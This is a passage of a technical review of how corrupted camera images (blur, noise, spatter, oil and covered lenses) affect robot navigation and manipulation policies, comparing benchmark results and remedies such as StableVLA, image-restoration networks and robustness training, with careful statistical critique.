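The adapters worked for depth, where they raised retention from 0.62 to 0.89, but failed badly for RGB. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch with the RGB encoder, a ResNet-50. A second sensor did not make up for it. ETPNav had clean depth readings throughout the RGB tests, but its success still fell to between 14% and 30% when its RGB encoder supplied poor features, because it needs RGB to recognise objects in its instructions, such as the sofa.

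### Trials on real robots

Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Uni-NaVid and ETPNav outside the simulator, on a wheeled robot in a laboratory, and counted the steps to the goal. They report a single outcome for each agent and condition. Both agents needed 25 steps with clean images. Uni-NaVid failed both with low light and noise and with dropout, while ETPNav needed 50 and 52 steps respectively. After augmentation training, those counts fell to 42 and 46.

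The order matches the simulations, but one outcome per condition is too few to tell how often either agent would fail. Zhang and Chen ran 20 trials for each of four tasks with NaVid on a four-legged robot. The robot reached the goal in 14 of 80 trials, and in 25 of 80 when their software first restored the images. The indoor tasks used artificial noise, and the outdoor ones had changing light and motion blur. Neither team's trials included a lens with real dirt on it.

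## StableVLA, robot arms with simulated corruption and real oil on the lens

*StableVLA*, by Yiyang Fu, Chubin Zhang and eight colleagues, reports a few trials of a real two-armed robot with either oil on a camera lens or a plastic cover over it. Most of the evidence comes from a simulator, where the team tested five vision-language-action models, including its own (also called StableVLA), on images with ImageNet-C corruptions.

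### The LIBERO tasks

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 130 simulated robot-arm tasks, designed to study how robots learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Researchers now also use four groups of ten tasks as a general test of robot policies. In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the arm puts one of two identical bowls on a plate, and only the bowls' positions show which one the instruction means. In LIBERO-Object, the arm picks up a different item in each task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same arrangement but changes what the arm has to do with them. LIBERO-Long contains longer tasks.

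The simulator ends an episode as a success when all of the task's conditions, such as On(bowl, plate) or Open(drawer), are true. The policies learn by imitation from 50 demonstrations per task, which people recorded by steering the simulated arm.

### Five models and eighteen corruptions

OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a large collection of robot recordings. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version that predicts a whole action chunk at once. π0.5, the successor to π0, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on robot and web data. VLA-Adapter has 0.5 billion parameters and was trained without the large collection of robot recordings. StableVLA is VLA-Adapter with one component replaced.

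Fu and colleagues used all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions (the main 15 and the extra 4) on LIBERO-Spatial. They left out frosted-glass blur on the other three LIBERO groups because its software was too slow to run during an episode. They tested only severities 3 to 5, so the results apply to badly corrupted images. They did not train any of the models on these corruptions for the test.

The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Long. Each model attempted each of the ten tasks 50 times per setting, so each success rate for corrupted images is an average over 18 settings of 500 episodes, or 9,000 in all.

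| Model | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 55.5% | 20.5% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.4% | 77.6% | 61.9% | 40.3% |
| π0.5 | 92.0% | 76.1% | 65.6% | 47.7% |
| VLA-Adapter | 94.4% | 63.5% | 41.0% | 26.2% |
| StableVLA | 93.6% | 76.3% | 62.4% | 45.3% |

The success rates of four of the models differ by at most 2.4 points with clean images but by up to 21.5 points at severity 5. A clean success rate above 90% is evidently a poor predictor of how well a policy will work with bad images. StableVLA performs nearly as well as π0.5 with a sixth of the parameters.

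The ranking is mixed on the other three groups of tasks. At severity 5, StableVLA leads on LIBERO-Spatial (82.0%, against 62.4% for π0.5) and LIBERO-Goal (71.9% against 64.2%), while π0.5 leads on LIBERO-Object (76.4% against 70.2%). π0.5's LIBERO-Goal average at severity 3 is probably too low, because its listed success rate under altered brightness is 8.2% at severity 3 but 97.2% at severity 4. If 8.2 is a misprint for 98.2, the severity 3 average rises from 87.2% to 92.2%, close to StableVLA's 93.4%.

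### Blur stops the arm, spatter hardly matters

The average over 18 corruptions combines settings in which the arm nearly always succeeds with others in which it nearly always fails. The results for some of the corruptions on LIBERO-Long at severity 5 were:

| Corruption | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 0.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% |
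| Gaussian blur | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Motion blur | 0.0% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Zoom blur | 0.0% | 13.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 11.2% |
| Speckle noise | 0.0% | 47.0% | 79.0% | 28.2% | 71.8% |
| Frost | 4.2% | 54.2% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 54.8% |
| Spatter | 2.2% | 71.8% | 90.0% | 36.2% | 87.2% |

π0.5 succeeded in 0.6% of episodes on average with the four blurs and in 61% with the other fourteen corruptions. Spatter cost it only two points. Defocus was already harmful at severity 3, where success on LIBERO-Long was 10.6% for π0.5, 49.6% for StableVLA and 57.8% for OpenVLA-OFT.

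RobustNav also tested four of these corruptions at severity 5. For its point-navigation robot with only a colour camera, motion blur was the mildest, followed by defocus, speckle noise and spatter. The order was reversed for StableVLA on LIBERO-Long. Grasping a handle plausibly depends more on the fine detail that blur removes than finding a doorway does, but four corruptions and two very different policies are too few for a general rule. The ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy predicted neither order, since speckle noise was the worst of the four for the classifier but the second mildest for the arm.

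Spatter may be less harmful in this test than on a real lens. *StableVLA*, like RobustNav, doesn't specify whether the splotches stay in place during an episode, as real dirt would. If the software draws new ones for each image, a splotch that hides the mug's handle in one image will probably be elsewhere in the next, and the policy can correct the arm's movement when it replans.

The blur results may exaggerate the danger, as ImageNet-C's do, if the software applies the blur to images about 224 pixels wide, the input width of StableVLA's encoder.

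### LIBERO-Plus and the value of a second camera

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, for example by moving the camera or rewording the instruction. They call one of the seven "sensor noise", although it contains no random noise. It consists of motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, frosted-glass blur and fog, each at five levels, so it mostly tests blur. Six of their ten models did as follows:

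| Model | Clean | Blur and fog | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 19.3% | 57.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 76.7% | 20.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 51.4% | 43.9 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.4% | 14.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 75.8% | 9.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% | 69.9 |

These losses are smaller than those at severity 5 in *StableVLA* partly because they include results under mild blur. The benchmark's Gaussian blur, for example, has a standard deviation of 1 pixel at the lowest level and 10 at the highest.

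Without a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT was less than two points worse with clean images but 25 points worse with blur and fog. Fei and colleagues also replaced camera images with black frames to simulate completely covered lenses. Success fell almost to zero when all cameras were black, but three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes when only the camera that views the whole table was black. A clean wrist camera can therefore make up for much of what a blocked table camera misses, at least in tasks whose layout the policy has seen in training. In another test, success fell sharply when the team moved the target objects, which suggests that the models had partly memorised where things were.

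To keep the benchmark difficult, the team removed tasks that all or most of the models they tried could solve. Success rates on the remaining tasks are therefore not estimates of how often a blurred camera makes a robot fail. The selection made little difference for blur and fog, where OpenVLA-OFT scored 76.7% before it and 75.8% on the final 1,601 tasks.

Further training on more than 20,000 altered demonstrations, some with blur and fog at other settings, raised the score of a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 78.6% to 89.3% in this category. As with NavTrust's remedies, the training and the test used the same types of corruption.

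Newer models have improved without such training. *DIVA* (2026) describes the official protocol, in which a policy trains only on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and attempts each altered task once. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 84.0% with blur and fog for a model that expresses its movements relative to what it sees. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% over all seven kinds of change, compared with 69.6% for the best model in the original study before the extra training. Defocus still impairs at least some recent models. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), another extension of LIBERO, the robot model GR00T N1.7's success rate fell from 67.0% at the mildest defocus to 64.0% and then 47.0% at the next two severities.

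### The case against the projector

A model's vision encoder divides each image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Each position in the list is called a channel. One channel might respond to round edges and another to the colour red. A small network called the projector then converts the lists into a form the language model can use.

Fu and colleagues argue that much of the damage from a corrupted image arises in the projector. They compared the model's internal features with and without corruption at successive stages, and found that the features deteriorated substantially at the projector. They attribute this to an ordinary projector passing on whatever the encoder produces, useful or not.

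This comparison alone is weak evidence, because features can change without altering the action, and a badly defocused image has already lost detail before it reaches the encoder. The team also argues that most models keep the encoder frozen, which leaves the projector as the natural place to suppress corruption. They include OpenVLA among these models, but Fei and colleagues describe its encoder as trained along with the rest of the model.

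Replacing the projector is a better test of the claim, because it shows whether the robot completes more tasks.

### How the adapter works

The replacement has two parallel paths, one with a filter and one without. The filter relies on the idea that channels describing the same object rise and fall together across the image, while random noise affects each channel differently. It works in five steps:

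1. It arranges the encoder's output as a table X, with a row for each patch and a column for each channel, and divides the channels into groups.
2. Within each group, it compares every pair of channels. It multiplies their values patch by patch and adds up the products, after a learned transformation of one of the two. In matrix form this is G = QᵀK, where Q = XW, K = X and W contains the learned weights. The team calls G a covariance, although the formula does not subtract the averages as a true covariance would.
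3. It turns each entry of G into a gate between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, A = 1 / (1 + e^(−τG)), where the model learns τ.
4. It passes X through a small two-layer network, which gives a transformed table V.
5. It multiplies the two, Z = VA, so that each output channel is a mixture of the channels in V, weighted by the gates.

Suppose an image has four patches and a mug fills the middle two. A channel for round edges has the values 0, 1, 1, 0, and so does a channel for the mug's colour. If we leave out the learned weights, the sum of their products is 2. With τ = 2, the gate is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98. A noisy channel might have the values 1, −1, 1, −1. Its products with either mug channel add up to 0, which gives a gate of 0.5.

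Fu and colleagues write that the gate for such a noisy channel should be near zero, but this formula gives a value near zero only when the sum is clearly negative. The derivation in their appendix includes a learned threshold that would lower the gate, but their adapter formula omits it. The filter as described therefore weakens unrelated channels without shutting them off.

Filtering can also remove fine detail that the gripper needs. The second path is an ordinary projector, and the model adds the two results:

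output = ordinary projector(X) + tanh(λ) × filter(X)

The team set λ to 0.3, which gives the filtered path a weight of 0.29. During training they also switched off the ordinary path at random to force the policy to use the filtered one. They did this 30% of the time for LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, 40% for LIBERO-Goal and never for LIBERO-Long, whose long tasks need precision throughout.

### What the adapter gained

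Averaged over the four groups of tasks and the three severities, the success rate with corruption was 79.1% for StableVLA and 58.5% for VLA-Adapter. That is a gain of 20.6 percentage points, or 35.2% relative to VLA-Adapter, which the team reports as a 35.2% improvement. On the same average, π0.5 scored 76.2% and OpenVLA-OFT scored 73.3%.

The improvement extends beyond random noise. On LIBERO-Long at severity 5, success rose from 1.0% to 25.0% with Gaussian noise, from 36.2% to 87.2% with spatter, and from zero to 52.6% with reduced contrast. Spatter and low contrast affect many channels together, so the explanation about unrelated channels doesn't obviously apply to them. But when the software stretched small regions of the image, StableVLA succeeded only 16.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% for VLA-Adapter.

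The team tested two variants to find out which part of the design mattered. Without the ordinary path, average success with corruption was 76.0%, so the filter alone accounts for most of the result. When they replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which makes the gates compete because they must add up to 1, the average fell to 62.8%. They take this as support for independent gates. However, the softmax version succeeded in only 72.2% of clean episodes on LIBERO-Spatial, so it had a problem there even without corruption. On LIBERO-Object it did about as well as the sigmoid version, with an average of 83.0% against 82.1%.

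The gains were also much smaller on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, in which the robot attempts chains of five tasks in surroundings it did not see in training. With clean images, VLA-Adapter completed 4.14 tasks per chain and StableVLA 4.17. At severity 5, the figures were 1.44 and 1.51. StableVLA did better with defocus (0.34 against 0.00) and spatter (3.74 against 3.23) but worse with snow, frost and altered brightness. The new projector clearly helps on LIBERO, but these results don't show that it protects against image corruption in general.

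### Whether encoder scores predict robustness

Before vision-language-action models became common, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) tested whether a robot builder could simply choose an encoder with a good score on an image benchmark. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, they froze 15 pretrained encoders and trained small policies on top of them for ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. Then they changed the lighting or the textures, or added distracting objects.

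Encoders pretrained for robot manipulation did not cope better than ordinary ones. One of them fell from 39.9% success to 6.6%. Among vision transformers, the type of encoder that most current models use, ImageNet accuracy predicted success after the changes poorly. The overlap between the encoder's attention map, which shows the image patches it weights most heavily, and the outlines of objects predicted success much better. This overlap was measured as intersection over union, and the encoders had not been trained to outline objects.

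Burns and colleagues checked this on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver in new positions and under new lighting. An encoder with a high outline score succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, and a manipulation encoder in none of 10. This agrees with the simulations, but with so few attempts the difference could be chance. They did not test blur or lens dirt, so it's unclear whether the outline score would predict robustness to those.

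The later results from *LIBERO-Plus* are another reason not to rely on the encoder alone. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA both combine the encoders SigLIP and DINOv2, but with blur and fog, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 76.7% of episodes and UniVLA in 25.3%. The models differ in their training and in how they produce actions, and the wrist camera accounts for part of OpenVLA-OFT's result.

### Oil and a plastic cover on a real lens

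For the real-world trials, Fu and colleagues used an Astribot S1 with its base and torso fixed, so that only the arms and grippers moved. The robot had four tasks: moving objects from one place to another, throwing a small basketball, pouring water, and packing a doll into a box and closing the lid. The team recorded 200 to 1,000 demonstrations for each task, trained three models on them, and ran ten trials per task in each setting.

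StableVLA reports the clean success rate and the changes from it. The table converts these changes into absolute success rates, in the order clean, oil and plastic cover.

| Task | π0.5 | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 100 / 90 / 70% | 80 / 50 / 20% | 80 / 70 / 60% |
| Throw basketball | 80 / 60 / 50% | 60 / 40 / 20% | 60 / 50 / 50% |
| Pour water | 70 / 50 / 50% | 40 / 30 / 20% | 40 / 40 / 30% |
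| Pack doll | 80 / 50 / 40% | 50 / 20 / 20% | 60 / 40 / 50% |
| Average | 82.5 / 62.5 / 52.5% | 57.5 / 35 / 20% | 60 / 50 / 47.5% |

Oil on the lens hurt performance far less than strong blur did in simulation, where it caused complete failure. This fits the optical model of a thin film. But the robot has three cameras, and the description mentions only "the camera lens". If the other two lenses stayed clean, those cameras may have supplied much of the information the robot needed, as the wrist camera did when Fei and colleagues blacked out the table camera.

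The team also added simulated noise and defocus to the real robot's images. Averaged over the tasks, StableVLA succeeded in 33% of trials with noise and π0.5 in 21%. With defocus, π0.5 did better, succeeding in 57% of trials compared with StableVLA's 47%. The defocus ranking was the opposite in the LIBERO simulator, where StableVLA averaged 55% and π0.5 27% at the same severities, 3 to 5.

The reversal could be due to differences between the real and simulated tasks, cameras and training data. It could also be due to the blur itself, because if the software blurred the full camera frames before shrinking them, the policy received a much milder blur. Either way, the simulator results would have been a poor guide for choosing a model for a robot with a defocused camera.

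### Absolute success and the drop from clean

*StableVLA* marks the model with the smallest drop as the most robust. By that measure, the StableVLA model ranks first both under oil, where it lost 10 points and π0.5 lost 20, and under the plastic cover, where it lost 12.5 and π0.5 lost 30. However, π0.5 still completed more tasks in both cases.

Measuring robustness by the drop in success rate favours models that start low, because they have fewer points to lose. When pouring water, VLA-Adapter fell from 40% to an average of 15% over the four kinds of corruption, while π0.5 fell from 70% to 40%. VLA-Adapter lost fewer points, 25 against 30, but succeeded less often. With noise, its success rate fell to zero.

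Dividing by the clean success rate, as NavTrust's retention score does, partly corrects for this. Under oil, StableVLA keeps 83% of its clean performance and π0.5 keeps 76%. This ratio helps show whether a design protects against corruption, but someone choosing a model for a robot in a greasy kitchen needs the absolute success rate under oil, which on these figures is higher for π0.5.

Which model looks better also depends on the example chosen. An opening figure in *StableVLA* shows success rates on the doll task of 50% for StableVLA, 40% for π0.5 and 20% for VLA-Adapter, which match the results with the plastic cover. With oil on the lens, π0.5 succeeded in 50% of trials of the same task and StableVLA in 40%.

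The new projector helped by both measures, with StableVLA doing better than VLA-Adapter under both oil and plastic. The two models' clean averages were almost the same, at 60% for StableVLA and 57.5% for VLA-Adapter.

### How much ten trials can show

If a robot succeeds in 5 of 10 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from about 24% to 76%. For 9 successes out of 10, it runs from 60% to 98%. These intervals are too wide to establish a ten-point difference from any single cell of the table.

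Combining the four tasks gives 40 trials per model and setting. Under oil, π0.5 succeeded in 25 and StableVLA in 20. The standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, with n trials each, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.625 × 0.375/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40) = 0.11

The difference is therefore 12.5 percentage points, give or take about 22, so chance could easily explain which model scored higher. The team would have needed about 240 trials with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Under the plastic cover, the two models differ by only two successes in 40.

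Comparisons of drops are even less certain, because each drop combines the errors of two success rates. StableVLA's success rate fell 10 points less than π0.5's under oil, with a margin of error of about 29 points either way. The trials don't establish that oil affected StableVLA, since it succeeded in 24 of 40 trials with a clean lens and 20 of 40 with an oily one.

Two of the larger effects exceed their margins of error. The plastic cover lowered π0.5's success rate by 30 percentage points, with a margin of about 19. With the cover on, StableVLA succeeded in 19 of 40 trials and VLA-Adapter in 8, a difference of 27.5 percentage points with a margin of about 20. This comparison is the best evidence from a real lens that the new projector helps.

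These margins account only for chance variation between trials. If every trial used the same smear of oil, the results show how the models cope with that smear, and a thicker smear or one elsewhere on the lens could affect them differently. Cleaning the lens and applying fresh oil between trials would reduce that uncertainty, but running more trials with the same smear would not.

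## The Corruption Restoration Transformer, repairing the image before the policy sees it

*StableVLA* makes a robot more robust by replacing a component inside its policy. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues, at Politecnico di Milano, leave the policy unchanged and put a second network, the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), between the camera and the policy. The CRT takes a corrupted image and outputs an estimate of the clean one, which the policy uses to predict its actions. This avoids retraining a model with billions of parameters, and one CRT can be used with several policies.

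Restoration hardly helped the segmentation networks on CLP, but those networks only labelled stored images. The CRT experiments instead measure whether a simulated arm completes its task.

### Ten episodes of training frames

The team trained one CRT for LIBERO-10 (also called LIBERO-Long), which has ten tasks, and another for Meta-World, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks. They ran existing policies with a clean camera and kept one successful episode per task. They then corrupted the recorded frames in software, so each corrupted frame has a clean version aligned with it pixel for pixel.

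This produced 27,310 pairs for LIBERO-10 and 21,350 for Meta-World, with 80% used for training and the rest for validation. The LIBERO-10 pairs come from only ten episodes, an average of 2,731 per episode, presumably because each frame appears once for every type of corruption. The set is therefore less varied than its size suggests. All ten episodes were successful, so the CRT had no training examples of the table after a failure, such as when the arm has knocked over a mug.

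The CRT is a vision transformer that learns which patches of an image help to reconstruct which others. The team adapted it from a network for 64 by 64 pixel images and enlarged it for LIBERO's 360 by 360 pixel images.

### Three measures of a good repair

During training, the CRT tries to minimise a weighted sum of three errors:

total loss = 10 × pixel error + 1 × structural error + 0.05 × adversarial error

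The pixel error, or L1 loss, is the average absolute difference between the restored image and the clean one. The structural error is 1 minus the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an average error of 5 grey levels out of 255 adds about 0.2 to the total, and a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.1.

The adversarial error comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish restored images from real clean ones. The CRT is penalised when the discriminator classifies its output as restored. This favours sharp, realistic images over the blurry ones that training on pixel errors alone tends to produce. The team gave the adversarial error a low weight so that the restored image would stay close to the true one.

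None of the three terms depends on the robot's task. Suppose a mug's handle fills 40 of the 129,600 pixels in a LIBERO frame. If the CRT erases the handle and each of those pixels is wrong by 100 grey levels, the average pixel error rises by only 0.03 grey levels, but the robot may no longer be able to grasp the mug.

### Success with drops, a square and missing lines

The software simulates water drops by placing semi-transparent, blurred circles at several random positions. These lack the upside-down image and dark rim of a real drop, so they look more like smears of grease. The solid black square covers the middle of the image, where the objects usually are. The other corruptions are Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 (about 51 grey levels) and black horizontal lines over 20% or 50% of the image.

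The table gives success rates on LIBERO-10 for π0.5 and for SmolVLA, a smaller model.

| Corruption | π0.5 | π0.5 with CRT | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 43% | 33% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% | 11% | 15% |
| Centred square | 65% | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Gaussian noise | 87% | 79% | 13% | 4% |
| Lines over 20% | 62% | 89% | 1% | 15% |
| Lines over 50% | 2% | 87% | 0% | 3% |

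The CRT restored nearly all the performance that π0.5 had lost to the drops, the square and the missing lines. The largest recovery, from 2% to 87% with the missing lines, may also have been the easiest, because most missing lines have an intact line close by and neighbouring lines of an image are usually similar.

Gaussian noise alone lowered π0.5's success rate by only three points, and restoration lowered it by another eight. The paper nevertheless lists this result among the recoveries. Its conclusion that π0.5 returns to within 1–3% of its clean performance is wrong for noise, where success after restoration was 12% below the clean rate.

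SmolVLA benefited much less from the same CRT. Even with restoration, its success rate on corrupted images never exceeded 15%, and with the square and with noise it was lower than without restoration. A repair that is good enough for one policy can evidently be inadequate for another.

The paper doesn't give the number of episodes, but all the LIBERO-10 rates are whole percentages, which would fit 100 episodes per setting. In that case, the gains of 19 points with drops and 24 points with the square exceed their margins of error, which are about 11 points. π0.5's eight-point loss with noise and SmolVLA's ten-point loss on clean images could both be due to chance.

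The Meta-World results make the harm to SmolVLA more credible. With clean images, restoration lowered its success rate from 58% to 47%. Most of the benchmark's rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 episodes and a margin of error of about six points. Restoration helped SmolVLA with every corruption on Meta-World, though with drops its success rate rose only from 40% to 43%.

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more easily disturbed by the subtle changes that restoration makes to an image. The training data may also be partly responsible, because the team describes only pairs with a corrupted input, and the CRT may therefore not have been trained to leave clean images unchanged.

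### What is behind the square

A restoration network can try to undo the distortion when a greasy film on the lens covers the mug, but an opaque spot over the mug blocks all of its light. Many different scenes would then produce the same corrupted image, and which one the network reconstructs depends on its training.

The pixel error encourages it to choose without showing any doubt. Suppose that, in training frames with the same surroundings, a dark mug with a pixel value of 50 was behind the spot 60% of the time, and a bare table with a value of 200 was there 40% of the time. The expected errors for three possible repairs are:

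- mug (50): 0.4 × 150 = 60
- table (200): 0.6 × 150 = 90
- a blend of the two (110): 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72

The network minimises its loss by drawing a complete mug every time, which is wrong in 40% of cases. With a squared-error loss, the best output would be the blend, a grey smear that at least looks uncertain. The discriminator makes the network even more likely to invent a mug, because a half-transparent one is easy to identify as a restoration.

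A mug that the restoration model draws in the wrong place can be more dangerous than a black patch. The policy may close the gripper on empty table, or swing the arm through the space where the real mug is standing. A person or a monitoring program can notice a black patch and stop the robot, but the restored image no longer shows the patch.

The LIBERO-10 test gives little indication of how often this would happen in a kitchen. The CRT trained on the same ten tasks and types of corruption used in the test, so it had already seen which objects belong on each table and roughly where. If someone has moved a mug since the training frames were recorded, the CRT could draw it in its old place.

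It's also unclear whether π0.5 used what the CRT drew in place of the square. The policy completed 65% of episodes with the square in view, so it often succeeded without the middle of the image. The CRT may have helped by correctly filling in the hidden objects, or only by removing a black shape that had disrupted the policy. Filling the square with plain table texture would help separate these explanations. If that also raised success to 89%, the details of the repair would hardly matter.

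The CRT restores each frame separately, so it can't combine frames to reduce guesswork the way *Let's See Clearly* does with video from moving cameras.

### Restoration on a real arm

The CRT experiments were all done in simulation. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, tested a similar idea on a real arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Their restoration network contains several "experts", and a small router selects one for each image. They trained it on 193 demonstrations from the same robot, using software to add blur, noise, darkness and other corruptions.

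The robot, using π0.5 as its policy, had to put a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster. When software added motion blur to the live images, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials without restoration and 35 of 40 with it. In a physically darkened room with added noise, restoration raised successes from 0 of 40 to 33 of 40. Both gains are far too large to be due to chance.

Restoration did no visible harm when the images were already clean, and the robot succeeded in all 40 trials. On recorded clean frames, it changed the predicted joint angles by only 0.015 degrees. Fang and colleagues left 10% of the training inputs clean, which may have taught the network to leave good images alone. But their policy was π0.5, which also tolerated the CRT well, so their result doesn't show whether training with some clean inputs would protect SmolVLA.

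To address the problem of the small handle, one version of the Corruption Restoration Transformer weighted errors on the gripper or a task object up to five times as heavily as errors elsewhere. With this version, the robot completed 19 of 20 cup trials under stronger blur, compared with none of 10 without restoration. Since this compares weighted restoration with no restoration, it doesn't show how much the weighting contributed.

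Restoration also takes time. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues report that the CRT takes 10–50 ms per inference and about 1 GB of graphics memory. They call this overhead negligible because a policy can take hundreds of milliseconds to run. On Fang and colleagues' robot, π0.5 took 116 ms, so the CRT would have lengthened each replan by 9% to 43% at those speeds. Fang and colleagues' own network restored both camera images in 1.3 ms, on different hardware.

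### Training the policy to tolerate corruption

The alternative to restoring the image is to train the policy to act correctly on a bad one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, did this with π0 and OpenVLA on LIBERO. Their method has three parts:

1. It calculates the small error in the demonstrated actions that most increases the policy's training loss, then trains the policy with that error included.
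2. It does the same for images, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 grey levels.
3. It applies larger changes from a prepared list, such as noise or a rotated image, and trains the policy to produce the same actions as for the clean image.

The first two are worst-case perturbations. The software looks for the most harmful change within a limit instead of adding random noise. For the third part, it chooses from the list by a score:

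score = recent increase in loss + √(ln n / nᵢ)

Here n is the number of training steps so far and nᵢ is the number in which the software has used perturbation i. The first term favours perturbations that currently do the most harm. The second favours those used less often, so that the software tries them again. After 1,000 steps, the second term is 0.13 for a perturbation used 400 times and 0.83 for one used 10 times.

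The table shows π0's success rates with six changes to the image. In the middle column, Guo and colleagues kept the training on action errors but left out the training on altered inputs.

| Change to the image | π0 | Action errors only | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 40.8% | 93.8% |
| Blur | 93.7% | 94.1% | 95.5% |
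| Altered colours | 61.7% | 53.9% | 69.5% |
| Rotation | 73.3% | 64.1% | 94.4% |
| Shift | 74.6% | 63.2% | 92.7% |

RobustVLA averages 90.0% over the six changes, compared with 62.6% for π0, and loses almost nothing on clean images. Training on action errors alone averages 62.0%, so nearly all of the benefit for images came from training on altered inputs. The policy may therefore not cope as well with a kind of dirt that isn't among the six changes.

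The list contains no water drops, grease or opaque patches. The blur is much milder than the blurs that stopped the arm in *StableVLA*. It is a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, though Guo and colleagues call it motion blur, and it lowered the ordinary π0's score by only about two points.

RobustVLA was also tested on a real arm, with 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks. Averaged over disturbances to the images, actions, surroundings and instructions, it succeeded 65.6 percentage points more often than π0. The image corruptions were again added by software. On one task, increasing the demonstrations from 25 to 100 raised π0's success rate from 37.5% to 65.0%, while RobustVLA reached 92.5% with only 25. Part of RobustVLA's advantage therefore came from π0 having too little data.

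### Changing only what misleads the policy

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) presents BYOVLA, a method that changes only part of the image and leaves the policy unchanged. It deals with clutter in the scene, such as an orange lying beside the carrot that the robot should pick up. At the start of an episode, the vision-language model GPT-4o lists everything in the image that is irrelevant to the task, and a segmentation network finds the corresponding pixels.

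BYOVLA then tests whether each irrelevant object affects the policy. It blurs the object and compares the policy's predicted movements before and after. An image editor removes the object and fills the gap with background only if the movements differ by at least 2 mm on average.

Five distracting objects lowered the success rate of the policy Octo by 40 percentage points from its usual 67%. BYOVLA restored it, but removing every irrelevant object did not. Hancock and colleagues think Octo was less familiar with heavily edited images than with clutter because it had trained on cluttered scenes. OpenVLA benefited about equally from both methods. The Octo result is another case in which an image that looked better to a person was worse for the policy.

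BYOVLA can't reveal a mug hidden by mud on the lens. When Guo and colleagues tested it with corrupted images, it raised π0's average over the six changes by only 4.0 points. It also took about 50 times as long per episode as RobustVLA, which took around 11 seconds. Hancock and colleagues saved time in their own trials by checking the objects only at the start of each episode.

### What each method must know in advance

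Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues propose restoring images only when the software detects a corruption, which would protect SmolVLA's performance when the camera is clean. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested such an approach with the policy X-VLA in 300 simulated cases, in which noise and black rectangles appeared during the task. When the software detected either, it filled the rectangles from the surrounding pixels and smoothed the image, a method that needed no training.

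Success rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, a gain of 7.0 points (95% interval 3.0 to 11.3). Restoration turned 33 failures into successes but 12 successes into failures. Restoring every image gained 6.7 points and did no measurable harm before the corruption appeared, so the switch had no clear advantage in this test.

All these methods rely on assumptions about the corruption or the scene:

| Method | What it changes | What it needs in advance |
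|---|---|---|
| CRT | every image | matched clean and corrupted frames, with the same kind of corruption and similar scenes |
| RobustVLA | the policy | a list of likely corruptions and access to the policy's weights |
| BYOVLA | selected objects in the image | the task, and an image clear enough to identify the objects |
| Restoration with a switch | images that look damaged | a rule for recognising damage |

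A rule for recognising damage can be very narrow. The *LIBERO-MAX* software looks for nearly black areas that cover at least 85% of the rectangle around them. A round fleck covers only π/4, or about 79%, so the software would not fill in even a perfectly black round spot of mud. It would also miss a film of grease, which has no black area.

Matched frames of the same scene with and without real dirt would make training more realistic, and Park and colleagues' removable glass plates could supply them for still scenes on a robot's own table. A new smear may still differ from those in the training set, as CLP's dirt differed from the dirt in *SIDL*, on which the networks were trained. None of the robot trials in these papers used a dirty lens, and Fang and colleagues list lens contamination as a subject for future tests.

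## How a small corruption grows or fades over an episode

Restoring the image or retraining the policy reduces the error in each action but usually doesn't eliminate it. A robot that replans dozens of times per episode adds a little more error each time. Whether it still completes the task depends on whether later actions correct or compound the earlier errors.

### A gripper that misreads its position

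Consider a constructed example with round numbers. A gripper has to line up with the handle of a mug. At each step it takes a new image, estimates its sideways distance from the handle and corrects a fraction K of that distance. If e is the true error and m is the camera's misreading, then

next e = e − K × (e + m) = (1 − K) × e − K × m

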